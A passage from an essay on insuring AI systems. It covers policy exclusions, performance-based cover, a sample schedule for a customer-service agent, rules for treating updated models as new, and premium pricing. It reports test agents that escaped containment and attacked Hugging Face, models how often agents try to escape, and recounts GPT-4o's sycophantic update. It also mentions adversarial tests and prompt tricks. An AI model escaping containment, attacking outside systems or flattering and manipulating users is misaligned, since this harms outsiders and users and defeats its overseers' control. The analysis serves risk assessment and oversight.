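Some exclusions apply whether or not the policyholder has an AI system. In *AI and Policy Wordings*, Hopkins (2026) shows a specimen exclusion that he presented to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. It excludes claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity", including the policyholder's failure to detect content that someone else made with AI. If a fraudster used a cloned voice to persuade the dishwasher firm to release a customer's address,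 and the customer sued, the firm might not be covered, even though it had not used any AI.

A broad definition of AI would include the models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing, released or not, but narrower wording might cause a dispute. Bloomberg Law quotes one form that defines AI as a system using "human-defined objectives". People gave OpenAI's agents a task, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. An insurer might say that the agents were no longer pursuing a human-defined objective during the attack. The developer could answer that the words describe the kind of system, not each thing it does, and I think that is the better reading. Another form avoids the problem by covering systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy". This second form is the better choice for buyers worried about agents that ignore their instructions, since the agents' autonomy led to the attack.

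### Insuring a level of performance

An insurer can promise to pay when a system performs worse than expected, instead of defining the system. Munich Re has sold this cover as aiSure since 2018. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that any type of model can qualify, and that the premium depends on how good the model is and how stable its performance has been. The insurer looks at how the developer builds and updates the model, then uses past results to estimate how often the model will fall short.

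Munich Re gives the example of a carmaker that uses AI for its final quality check. Suppose the policy sets a target of missing no more than 1 percent of defective cars, and the factory produces 10,000 defective cars a year, so the target allows 100 misses. If the cameras get dirty and the model misses 250, the carmaker has 150 more faulty cars on the road than the target allows. If each car costs $2,000 to fix, a policy that covers the extra misses would pay $300,000.

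There is no standard for what a policy insures. The insurer Mosaic offers up to €15 million of aiSure cover. Its head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that Mosaic sets the threshold for each customer according to the model and the guarantee the customer has given its own buyers.

This approach works well when the harness changes, because the target applies to what the whole system does and nobody has to argue about whether it is still the same model. If the carmaker replaced the software around its model and the miss rate rose to 2.5 percent, the insurer would owe the same $300,000, unless the policy also restricted such changes.

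But a policy that pays only when a system misses its average accuracy target can leave a serious accident uncovered. Suppose the dishwasher firm's chatbot has a target of 99 percent correct answers and gets 99.5 percent right. With 240,000 questions a year, it still gives 1,200 wrong answers, and one of them could cause a flood in an apartment. The policy would pay nothing for the flood because the chatbot beat its target.

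Performance cover can also fail to pay the people a mandate is meant to protect. Munich Re sells one version that pays a software company's customers when its product falls short of a guarantee, and another that pays a firm for losses it suffers from its own AI. Neither requires anyone to be legally liable, which makes claims quicker, but neither compensates other people the AI harms. A third version covers lawsuits, including discrimination claims. A law on compulsory insurance would have to specify this third kind, or a developer might comply by buying a policy that pays only the developer or its customers.

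Armilla, an agency that sells AI cover backed by Lloyd's insurers, uses a looser test. Armilla says its cover is triggered when an AI system fails to perform as intended, which includes critical errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A consultant quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers, says the cover pays if a chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters and causes financial loss". According to FF News, a later version of the policy has separate headings for model errors, harmful outputs and failures by AI agents. The flooded apartment seems much more likely to be covered by this kind of policy, since the firm never intended its chatbot to give wrong advice, though the firm would still need some record of what it did intend.

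*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares how much these products claim to cover. It lists 55 kinds of AI threat. Judging by public descriptions, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's policy appears to cover 44 of them, the highest count, while Armilla's liability policy appears to cover 30 and Munich Re's aiSure 12. These counts come mostly from marketing material, because the contracts are generally not public, and the paper warns that counts based on contracts would be much lower. aiSure's count may be lower partly because Munich Re promises something more precise.

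This approach is poorly suited to the July break-ins. The Mosaic policy pays for missed accuracy targets, not cyberattacks, and an agent can meet every target while attacking another company. Armilla's looser trigger seems more likely to cover the break-ins, because nobody intended the agents to escape. However, the insurer Chaucer sells a package in which Armilla's policy covers the behavior of AI models only "where no cyber event has occurred". A break-in is a cyber event, so the claim would go to the package's cyber and technology policy. That policy covers breaches and liability for technology services, but an internal test isn't a service to anyone. A developer with this package could therefore find that neither policy covers the attack.

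### A schedule for a customer-service agent

For frontier developers, Weil's approach seems clearly the best basis for a mandate, because their most dangerous systems may be unreleased and any list would be out of date within weeks. A small deployer's insurer, however, needs to know what a chatbot can do before it can set a price of about $20,000. It could ask for a schedule of systems without limiting cover to those listed, just as a builder's insurer asks for an estimate of wages but also covers workers hired later.

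Suppose the dishwasher firm turns its chatbot into an agent that can book repairs and give refunds. The hypothetical schedule below uses most of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's list and adds a few of the questions Hopkins suggests insurers ask, such as who checks the output.

| Field | Entry | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Insured firm | The dishwasher firm | Nothing |
| Purpose | Questions about installing and using the firm's dishwashers; repair bookings; refunds | Nothing |
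| Users and place | Customers in the United States, about 20,000 conversations a month | Up to 30,000 conversations, with the premium adjusted at year-end |
| Model | One named version from one provider | A named backup may run for up to 72 hours during an outage |
| Fine-tuning | None | Nothing |
| System prompt | The version in use on January 1 | Tone and wording, but not the safety instructions |
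| Safety filters | On for both questions and answers | Stricter settings |
| Harness | Named software, at most ten steps per request, no delegation to other agents | Fewer steps |
| Data sources | The firm's current manuals | New manuals that an employee has checked |
| Tools and permissions | Read the signed-in customer's own orders, book repairs, give refunds | Refunds of any amount up to $200 |
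| Memory | The current conversation only | Nothing |
| Human approval | Employees handle larger refunds and all questions about wiring | Employees may take over more kinds of question |
| Performance | At least 490 of 500 test questions right each month | Any higher score |
| Test copies | Covered, if the firm uses invented customer data and sets them up without outside access | Any setting above, for up to 30 days |

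The schedule's permissions address Willison's trifecta by restricting the private data the agent can read, because the agent has to read messages from strangers and reply to them. A customer who tricks the agent into revealing everything it can read will see only his own orders.

The performance field describes how good the system is and shouldn't decide which losses the insurer pays for. A score of 490 out of 500 would still mean about 400 wrong answers a month if the test questions were typical and each conversation contained one question. Those wrong answers are the reason for buying liability insurance, so the policy has to cover them even when the agent meets its target.

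The last field is there because of the July break-ins. It depends on how the firm sets up the test, not on whether the containment works, because a policy that covered test copies only while they had no outside access would stop applying the moment an agent escaped.

Someone also has to decide what happens when an entry in the schedule is wrong. Underwriters already ask AI companies for test results and details of human oversight, according to Help Net Security, and sometimes make the answers part of the policy. Halbreich warns that an insurer may then treat an answer as a warranty, a promise whose breach can let the insurer refuse a claim. The dishwasher firm could lose cover for a flood because it had misreported its refund limit. To avoid this, the schedule could mark a few entries, such as the safety filters, as conditions of cover and treat the rest as information for setting the price.

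A firm that stays within every range can still end up with a system that nobody has tested. Eight of the fields let the firm change how the live agent is built or used. If each had only three permitted settings, there would be 6,561 combinations. Some would be worse than the original even though each change looked harmless. For example, a stricter filter that blocked any mention of electric shocks might also block the warning to unplug the machine. The insurer can't test thousands of combinations in advance, but the monthly test applies to whichever one the firm is using. That test would catch the missing warning only if some of the 500 questions were about electrical safety.

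## When does an updated system count as a new one?

The schedule for the dishwasher firm's agent covers changes that the firm and its insurer foresaw in January, but the firm will also make others. If it makes two of these a week, or about 100 a year, and the insurer spends $500 assessing each one, the assessments would cost about $50,000 a year, two and a half times the firm's $20,000 premium. The firm would also have to wait for permission to correct a mistake.

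Suppose no change needs an assessment. By December the firm could have given the agent a different model, removed its filters and let builders use it to plan the plumbing of apartment blocks. The insurer would cover all of this for the premium it set for a chatbot that answered questions about hoses.

An obvious compromise is to assess only the important changes. However, even the company that makes a change can misjudge how important it is.

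### An update that OpenAI expected to be subtle

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The company expected users to notice little difference, so it didn't announce the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

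The update combined several changes, including new ways to use memory, recent data and user feedback. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

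OpenAI had tested the new version before releasing it. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and decided to release it.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT had run on the old version, the new version, the new version with different instructions, and the old version again, all under the name GPT-4o.

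Suppose a similar update reached the dishwasher firm's chatbot. When a customer writes that the hose feels tight enough, the chatbot now agrees instead of telling him to check it with a wrench, as it would have before. If the policy identified the model only by name, the insurer would have no reason to review the chatbot again. Requiring approval for every change could be worse, because the firm would have to wait before correcting the instructions.

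OpenAI's account mentions risks to mental health but no specific injuries, so an insurer can't use it to estimate what the update might have cost. One lesson OpenAI drew was that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. An insurer couldn't apply that literally, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, often combining many minor adjustments in one update.

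### Judging a change by what was changed

European regulators have had to draw this line for medical software, such as a program that looks for tumors in scans. Each device has an identifier with two parts. The UDI-DI identifies the model of device, and the UDI-PI identifies the unit of production, which for software means the particular release. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires a new UDI-DI when a modification changes any of the following:

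- the software's original performance
- its safety or intended use
- how it interprets data

The regulation's examples of changes that require a new UDI-DI include new or modified algorithms, database structures, operating platforms and architecture, as well as new user interfaces and new connections to other systems. Minor revisions need only a new UDI-PI. These are generally bug fixes, security patches, efficiency improvements and usability changes not made for safety. *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), guidance from a group of national regulators called the MDCG, adds that a new name, model number, critical warning or interface language requires a new UDI-DI.

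OpenAI's update would probably have needed a new UDI-DI under these rules, because retraining arguably modifies the algorithm. But so would almost every other update to a model, however harmless. The part of the test about performance and safety is more useful, but OpenAI could have applied it correctly only if it had known what its own tests had missed. The MDCG leaves the manufacturer to evaluate each change, so the manufacturer will classify an update without accounting for any problem it has missed.

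The rules for machines with interchangeable parts are more helpful to insurers. A hospital can order a CT scanner in many combinations of table, tube and console. The manufacturer gives one UDI-DI to a group of combinations described in its technical documents, and a separate UDI-PI to each scanner. An insurer could likewise treat the thousands of settings permitted by the agent's schedule as one insured system, while the firm recorded which setting was in use. The identifier would only distinguish one system from another. Under the European Parliament and Council's regulation, a UDI-DI in the database is not grounds for assuming that the device meets the legal requirements.

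Car regulators use a narrower test. In many countries an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs software updates to approved vehicles. Manufacturers identify the relevant software with an RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, defines each number as representing the software that matters for approval under one UN regulation, so steering and braking can have separate numbers. The software company itemis explains that the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension. The number changes if the update leads to an extension or a new approval, so an update to the music player would not change the steering number.

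An insurer could copy this by keeping separate records for different kinds of loss. If the dishwasher firm changed how its agent calculates refunds, the insurer could review the risk of financial errors without reviewing the installation advice again. That works when the refund calculator is a separate piece of software, but it works badly for changes to the model itself, because retraining can affect every answer. For example, after OpenAI changed how GPT-4o learned from feedback, the model became more likely to encourage angry people.

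Cars also contain parts from other companies, much as the dishwasher firm's agent contains another company's model. A May 2026 document listed by GlobalAutoRegs shows that a UN working group was still discussing how to apply the RXSWIN to components and separate technical units.

A numerical test would leave less to the manufacturer's judgment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use one to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. The company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than a third of the original model's training computation.

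A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The fixed threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 12 trillion words and publishes its weights. The Commission notes that training computation is typically proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. Another company would therefore have to train the model on more than 4 trillion additional words to exceed one-third of the original computation. If it trained the model on 12 million words to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, it would use a millionth of the original computation. The modified model could be much more dangerous, but an insurer relying on the one-third test would treat it as unchanged.

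The one-third test has a different purpose, to spare small companies from paperwork. The Commission says few modifications may currently meet it. It also says the guidelines are not binding and don't apply to liability law, so insurers don't have to follow them.

The Commission treats a developer's changes to its own model differently. It considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training on a vast amount of data. Whatever the developer does to the model afterward, it remains the same model, so the flattering GPT-4o would be the same model as the one it replaced. The developer of a model with systemic risk must still assess the model's risks continuously, and may need to do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. An insurer could similarly keep a policy in force while it reassesses the system.

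### Agreeing on changes in advance

A firm often knows months ahead what it wants to change. In December 2022 Congress let medical device makers get such changes reviewed in advance by adding "predetermined change control plans" to Title 21 of the U.S. Code. A manufacturer describes future changes that would normally require a new application or notification, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan. The manufacturer can then make any change consistent with the plan without asking again.

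The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. Suppose a company sells software that finds lung tumors in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software every six months on images from new brands of scanner, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 95 percent of the tumors in a fixed set of 2,000 scans. Some modifications still require a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The company would probably have to apply again if it wanted the software to diagnose heart disease.

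The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get approval for a poor product by promising to improve it. The FDA can also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate. Another condition in the U.S. Code prevents a gradual decline by allowing only the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one changed under the plan, to serve as a predicate.

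Insurers could use the same principle for updates. Suppose the dishwasher firm's agent answers 495 of 500 test questions correctly in January, and the policy allows each monthly update to score up to two questions lower than the version before it. After 12 updates, the score could fall to 471. With 20,000 conversations a month and one question in each, the agent's wrong answers would rise from about 200 a month to 1,160, even though every update stayed within the policy's limit. Comparing every update with the January version would prevent this, as would the minimum score of 490 in the agent's schedule.

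The EU's AI Act also treats planned changes more leniently. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, a provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and must do so again after a "substantial modification". As adopted in 2024, the Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

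Suppose the dishwasher firm's hiring model learns from new applications every month, as its provider planned. These routine updates would not be substantial modifications. If the provider began selling the model to choose which employees to dismiss, the new purpose would require another assessment even if the weights stayed the same.

An insurer should be wary of excusing every planned change, because a planned change can still go wrong, as OpenAI's planned use of user feedback in its GPT-4o update did. The insurer should therefore base advance approval on both a description of the change and a required test result, such as the tumor software's 95 percent.

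Insurers could collect such plans at the yearly renewal. In his interview with Help Net Security, Halbreich advises risk managers to start asking product teams several months ahead what they are running and what they expect to test or release during the next policy period. The dishwasher firm could report in October that it wants its agent to start accepting photographs of leaks in March. The insurer could then set the tests before the policy began, so the firm wouldn't have to negotiate in March.

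This works less well for the model, because the firm may not know what its supplier will change. The firm's plan can still specify how well any updated model must perform before the firm uses it.

### When should an insurer look again?

Weil suggests several events that should trigger re-underwriting, a fresh assessment by the insurer. His examples are a new frontier training run, a decision to publish the weights of a model previously available only through the developer's own service, and capabilities beyond those the insurer initially evaluated. The existing policy would still cover ordinary updates within the evaluated range, which the insurer would monitor.

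Each trigger relies on a different kind of evidence. A training run changes the system itself, and the developer knows about it in advance. A new capability is a change in measured behavior, which may surprise the developer. Publishing the weights leaves the model the same but changes who can run it, and therefore who is exposed to it.

When the insurer should assess an update also depends on the trigger. A developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded, so the insurer has to assess a release beforehand. It should also assess a training run before it starts, because the July break-ins showed that a model can harm outsiders during testing. A new capability can trigger an assessment only once someone measures it. If the developer tests for hacking ability every three months, the insurer could unknowingly cover a much more dangerous model for most of that time.

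An advance plan could shorten the delay. Suppose a developer tells its insurer that it will train a model using up to five times as much computation as its last one, and will test the model for hacking ability four times during training. The insurer agrees to cover the run as long as the scores stay below a certain level. If a score goes above that level, the developer must keep the model away from outside networks until the insurer completes a new assessment.

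Weil's three example triggers would have missed the GPT-4o update, which made the model more flattering. OpenAI didn't start a new frontier training run or publish the weights, and more flattery isn't a new capability in the usual sense. A developer could also turn off an existing model's safeguards for a test without meeting any of the triggers. Weil says that the Hugging Face attack revealed weakened safeguards. He offers the triggers only as examples, and I would add the removal of a safeguard and any new access to outside systems.

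#### What behavior tests can miss

Measuring behavior can reveal a problem that nobody recognized as a change. In the Help Net Security interview, Halbreich considers a customer who discovers that a model's answers have been getting worse for 18 months. This could happen to the dishwasher firm if it launched new machines and forgot to give the agent their manuals. No rule about updates would apply, because nobody had updated anything. The monthly test could still show the decline if it included questions about the new machines.

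Tests are better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. Suppose the 500 monthly questions are a random sample of what customers ask. An agent that gets 1 percent of answers wrong will score at least 490 about 99 percent of the time. If an update raises the error rate to 3 percent, the score will fall below 490 nearly nine times in ten. But if the update causes the agent to tell 1 customer in 10,000 to plug in a wet machine, about two customers a month would get this advice, and there is a 95 percent chance that the test would include no such case.

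The firm can improve those odds by asking many more questions about electricity, but it has to think of the danger first. Even then, it may not test for it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process didn't include a test for it.

#### The same system with more to lose

Changes in exposure are easier to measure, because the firm can count conversations, customers and countries. If conversations rise from 20,000 to 60,000 a month, the insurer can expect about three times as many mistakes from the same agent. It can estimate this without retesting the agent, so adjusting the premium at year-end may be enough.

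An AI agent can become riskier when a new group of people starts using it. A homeowner who follows its bad advice may flood one apartment, while a builder who follows the same advice may repeat the mistake in 80. The agent's test score would be the same in both cases. An insurer therefore needs to know about changes to the system, its behavior and its exposure, because any one of these can increase the risk even if the others stay the same.

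#### Reassessing without starting again

Calling an updated system "new" can create a gap in cover. Claims-made policies may have a retroactive date, and don't cover errors made before it. Halbreich says insurers often set this to the date when the customer first bought cover from them.

Suppose the dishwasher firm has a claims-made policy and its agent gives a customer bad advice in March. In September the firm switches models, and the insurer cancels the policy and issues another with a retroactive date of September 1. The customer sues in November. The new policy doesn't cover the March error, and the claim comes too late for the old policy unless the firm bought extra time to report claims. If the insurer had assessed the new model and amended the existing policy instead, the customer's claim would still have been covered.

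A compulsory insurance law could prevent this by requiring insurers to keep the original retroactive date when they reassess a system. Weil's approach makes the problem easier to avoid, because his policies would cover the developer and wouldn't have to end when a model did.

### Eight changes to a customer-service agent

The table shows one way to sort changes to the dishwasher firm's agent that its schedule doesn't already permit. "Automatic" means the firm can make the change and record it. "Notice" means the firm must tell the insurer but doesn't need an answer. "Fresh assessment" means the insurer has to agree to cover the change.

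| Change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A security patch to the harness that leaves its tools and permissions alone | Automatic | Waiting would leave a known weakness open |
| A return to an earlier version that the insurer has assessed | Automatic | The insurer already knows the risk |
| An urgent change to make the safety instructions stricter | Notice within two days | The firm needs to act quickly, but stricter instructions can have side effects |
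| The supplier updates the named model | Notice, with a new 500-question test | Behavior can change while the name stays the same |
| A new tool that looks up the signed-in customer's delivery date | Notice before launch | The tool reads little and can't change anything |
| The firm removes the filter on answers | Fresh assessment | More dangerous answers could reach customers |
| The supplier replaces the model with a successor | Fresh assessment | The insurer's evidence concerns a different model |
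| The firm offers the agent to builders | Fresh assessment | One mistake could damage a whole apartment block |

The details of a change can move it to another category. If the delivery tool could read every customer's orders, it would need a fresh assessment. A return to an earlier version shouldn't be automatic if that version has a security flaw the firm has since patched.

Small changes can also add up to a large one, as OpenAI found when it combined improvements that had each looked good. The policy could require a fresh assessment after, say, ten notices in a year. The insurer would compare the agent with the version it last assessed to see the combined effect.

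The hardest case is when the supplier replaces the model, because the dishwasher firm may have no choice. Its policy schedule allows a named backup for up to 72 hours, which may be too short for a fresh assessment. If so, and if insurance is compulsory, the firm would have to turn the agent off or break the law. To avoid this, the policy could provide 30 days of temporary cover if the firm reported the replacement promptly and the new model passed the monthly test.

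Temporary cover would expose the insurer to accumulation, because all its customers with the same supplier would switch to the unassessed model at about the same time. The insurer could reduce this risk by assessing the new model as soon as the supplier made it available for testing. It would need to do most of this work only once, and each business could then run its own questions to check how the model behaved with its own harness and manuals.

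The policy should list these categories rather than ask the firm whether a change is "material" or "significant". A small firm is less likely than OpenAI was to answer that question correctly, and it has a reason to answer no if a yes means delay. But it can reliably report that it removed a filter or that its supplier updated the model.

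## How can a premium be set when there is almost no loss history?

A car insurer can set its prices using millions of past claims. If 5 percent of its drivers made a claim last year and the average claim cost $6,000, it can expect to pay about $300 per driver next year. An insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of customers, none of which has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that a $2 billion policy is for. Smaller AI claims exist, but data on them goes out of date quickly. CSIS cites figures from the AI insurer Testudo showing that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, and by 137 percent in the last year.

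### What the premium has to pay for

An insurer adds up four things:

Premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital + charge for uncertainty

The expected loss in a premium is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. Expenses include staff, brokers, inspections and lawyers. The cost of capital is the return investors want for putting up the money the insurer would need in a bad year. The insurer adds a charge for uncertainty because it may have misjudged the chance of a claim.

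Suppose a frontier developer buys a $2 billion policy, and experts put the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount between 0.2 percent and 2 percent. The expected annual loss is $4 million to $40 million. At a rate on line of 10 percent, the top of the range that insurers gave Trout, the premium would be $200 million, which is 5 to 50 times the expected loss.

The table shows where the money might go for the developer and for the dishwasher firm, which has a 4 percent chance each year of a flood that costs its insurer $350,000. It assumes that the developer's insurer sets aside $1 billion of capital, on which investors want 10 percent a year. The insurer can set aside less than $2 billion because the capital behind its other policies would also be available, unless those policies had large losses at the same time. The expenses are illustrative, and the charge for uncertainty is whatever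 remains.

| Part of the premium | Dishwasher firm, $1 million limit | Developer, 0.2% chance | Developer, 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $14,000 | $4 million | $40 million |
| Expenses | $4,000 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost of capital | $1,000 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Charge for uncertainty | $1,000 | $76 million | $40 million |
| Total | $20,000 | $200 million | $200 million |

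Expected claims make up 70 percent of the dishwasher firm's premium but at most 20 percent of the developer's. The developer's premium depends more on how much capital the insurer must set aside than on whether the chance of a claim is 0.2 percent or 2 percent. If the insurer had to set aside $1.8 billion, the cost of capital would rise by $80 million, more than twice the $36 million gap between the lowest and highest expected loss.

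This limits how much an insurer can lower a premium to reward safety. If the dishwasher firm halves its chance of a flood, the insurer saves $7,000 a year, or 35 percent of the premium. If the developer halves its chance of a catastrophe, the insurer saves $2 million to $20 million, or 1 to 10 percent. An insurer that halved the $200 million premium in return for a precaution, as in the earlier example, would give up $100 million and probably lose money. Even if the precaution halved the chance of a catastrophe and removed the whole charge for uncertainty, the insurer would save only $60 million to $78 million.

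A developer could therefore get a bigger discount for letting outsiders examine its systems than for making them safer. Weil sees an advantage in this, because the charge for uncertainty would work as a tax on systems that are hard to evaluate. But a developer can also be very open about a dangerous system.

Trout gives typical prices for two existing kinds of cover, which show how unusual a rate of 10 percent is.

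| Cover | Premium as a share of the limit | Premium at that rate for a $2 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $1 million to $10 million |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $6 million to $60 million |
| Frontier AI | 6% to 10% | $120 million to $200 million |

Some very large and complex cyber policies cost about ten times the usual rate, which would bring them close to the frontier AI range. The last row is an extrapolation from rates that insurers gave Trout only for much smaller limits.

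The frontier rates also look high by the insurance industry's own standard, but that standard suits cover with steady claims. It is based on the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Trout says that insurers typically aim for 40 to 60 percent, and that a ratio below 40 percent suggests they are charging too much. If the developer's insurer aimed for 50 percent, it would charge $8 million to $80 million, about the same as for technology errors. If it charged $200 million, its loss ratio would average between 2 and 20 percent. But it would pay nothing in at least 98 years out of 100 and could owe ten times its yearly premium in the others, so it would need to charge much more than its average claims.

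### Estimating a loss from its causes

When insurers have few past claims, they can model how a loss would happen and estimate each step separately. Trout reports that they do this for natural catastrophes, nuclear power, terrorism and pandemics. Modeling costs more than using past claims, so they usually do it only when the possible loss is very large.

Suppose a developer runs 200 tests a year on agents that can hack. In 1 percent of the tests an agent tries to escape, and containment fails in 2 percent of those attempts. Of the agents that escape, 5 percent shut down a hospital network and cause $2 billion of harm. The yearly chance of a full claim is 200 × 1% × 2% × 5%, or 0.2 percent. If containment fails in 20 percent of attempts instead, the chance is 2 percent. Uncertainty about this one step could produce the whole range in the example above.

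The insurer can narrow the range by paying specialists to try to break out of the containment. It would have to ask experts to estimate the last step, because nobody can release an agent into a hospital's computers to see what happens. It would also need new estimates for each model, since a more capable agent might try to escape more often and succeed more often.

Reports of near misses would help. In this example a developer would have a catastrophe about once in 500 years but two escape attempts a year. Five such developers would have about ten attempts a year, so insurers could learn fairly soon how often agents try to escape and how often containment holds. CSIS proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a database of AI incidents, modeled on the system that collects safety reports in American aviation. CSIS calls the database the cheapest of its four recommendations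 and says the others depend on it.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants such reports to use common categories. Its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board recommends recording what failed, how long it took someone to notice, and which safeguard prevented or limited the loss.

Nuclear insurers rely on inspections as well as models. American Nuclear Insurers gives each plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the plant's basic premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry's own inspection body usually keeps private. This suggests that the insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, although all three groups of inspectors could be missing the same problems.

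Trout also describes a 1981 study that calculated the accident rate implied by nuclear insurers' premiums, which was about one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor. A 1975 government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the study came out two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have learned from that accident. Premiums also include charges for capital and uncertainty, and unless the study removed them, it would have overstated the accident rate the insurers expected.

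Insurers are trying to develop similar methods for AI. Michael von Gablenz, who leads the team that insures AI at Munich Re and HSB, told Risk & Insurance that asking customers extra questions is not enough. His team employs research scientists and has developed a separate pricing method for models whose workings nobody can fully explain. According to the same article, underwriters at Westfield Specialty consider whether a model tends to produce discriminatory answers. Other underwriters want good audit trails and someone who can override the model.

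### What the AIUC-1 standard tests

AIUC bases the price of cover for AI agents partly on adversarial tests. Fortune (2025) reports that independent auditors try to make an agent fail, invent facts, leak data or act dangerously, and that passing agents could get better terms, much as drivers do for having airbags. According to Reinsurance News, AIUC says the price and availability of its cover depend directly on the test results.

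The company's standard, AIUC-1, requires outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for:

- harmful answers, including risky advice, bias and deception
- answers outside the agent's purpose, such as medical advice from a shopping assistant
- hallucinations
- misuse of tools, such as unauthorized actions
- other serious risks identified for that particular agent

The version AIUC published in July 2026 also calls for quarterly test attacks that use hidden instructions and other tricks. A tester might try to get a $500 refund from the dishwasher firm's agent when the limit is $200. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a consultancy's summary, says a certificate lasts twelve months but stays valid only if the quarterly tests continue.

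Like the dishwasher firm's monthly test, these tests can miss rare failures. ElevenLabs says its voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, but its announcement gives no failure rate. Suppose an agent passed all 5,835, and the tests were a random sample of its real conversations. By a standard statistical rule, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, would be 3 divided by the number of tests, or about one failure in 1,900 conversations. At that limit, the dishwasher firm's 240,000 conversations a year would include more than 120 failures. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the insurer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

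In practice the tests are attacks, so they aren't a random sample of what an agent meets in use. An agent may fail less often with ordinary customers than with professional attackers, but it may also face a trick the testers didn't think of. The insurer therefore can't convert a test score directly into an expected number of claims. It has to compare scores with claims over several years, which is another reason to collect this data now.

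AIUC-1 is less useful for pricing a $2 billion policy. It calls for companies to "implement or document" safeguards against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, but has no separate quarterly test by outsiders for either. A frontier developer's insurer would need two other kinds of test. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as break into a secure network, which can show the insurer how large a loss could be. Safety evaluations measure how often the model does such things without permission and whether the safeguards stop it, which helps the insurer estimate the chance of a loss.

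AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in outside assessments. It also warns that relying on a few assessors or methods could lead to "correlated false confidence". If every insurer used the same tests and those tests missed a flaw, they would all charge too little.

### Measuring exposure and correcting the premium

The price also depends on the exposure, the amount of activity that the insurer covers. Insurers could measure it in several ways for AI.

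| Measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users or conversations | Easy to count, and suits a chatbot that gives advice | Counts a homeowner and a builder with 80 apartments the same |
| Agent actions | Suits agents that make bookings or payments | Counts a $5 refund and a $50,000 transfer the same |
| Revenue | Appears in the company's accounts | Stays flat if the price halves and use doubles |
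| Training computation | Includes models that the developer hasn't released | Changes little when someone removes a safeguard |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so they had no customers and earned no revenue. An insurer that based its premium only on the number of customers or on revenue would have charged nothing extra for the activity that caused the harm. This is a reason to combine several measures, as Weil would.

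For agents that handle money, AIUC suggests looking at the size and speed of the transactions they can make, and how long it would take to detect and reverse a mistake. Suppose the dishwasher firm's agent can give 100 refunds an hour of up to $200 each. If a fault goes unnoticed for six hours, the firm could lose $120,000. If the firm checks every hour, it could lose only $20,000, even though the number of conversations would be the same.

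Insurers rarely know the exposure in advance, so they can estimate it and correct the premium at year-end, as they do in workers' compensation. A roofer costs more to insure than a clerk, so the correction has to account for the kind of work people did as well as how much they earned. Changing the model mid-year is similar, because it changes the risk in each conversation.

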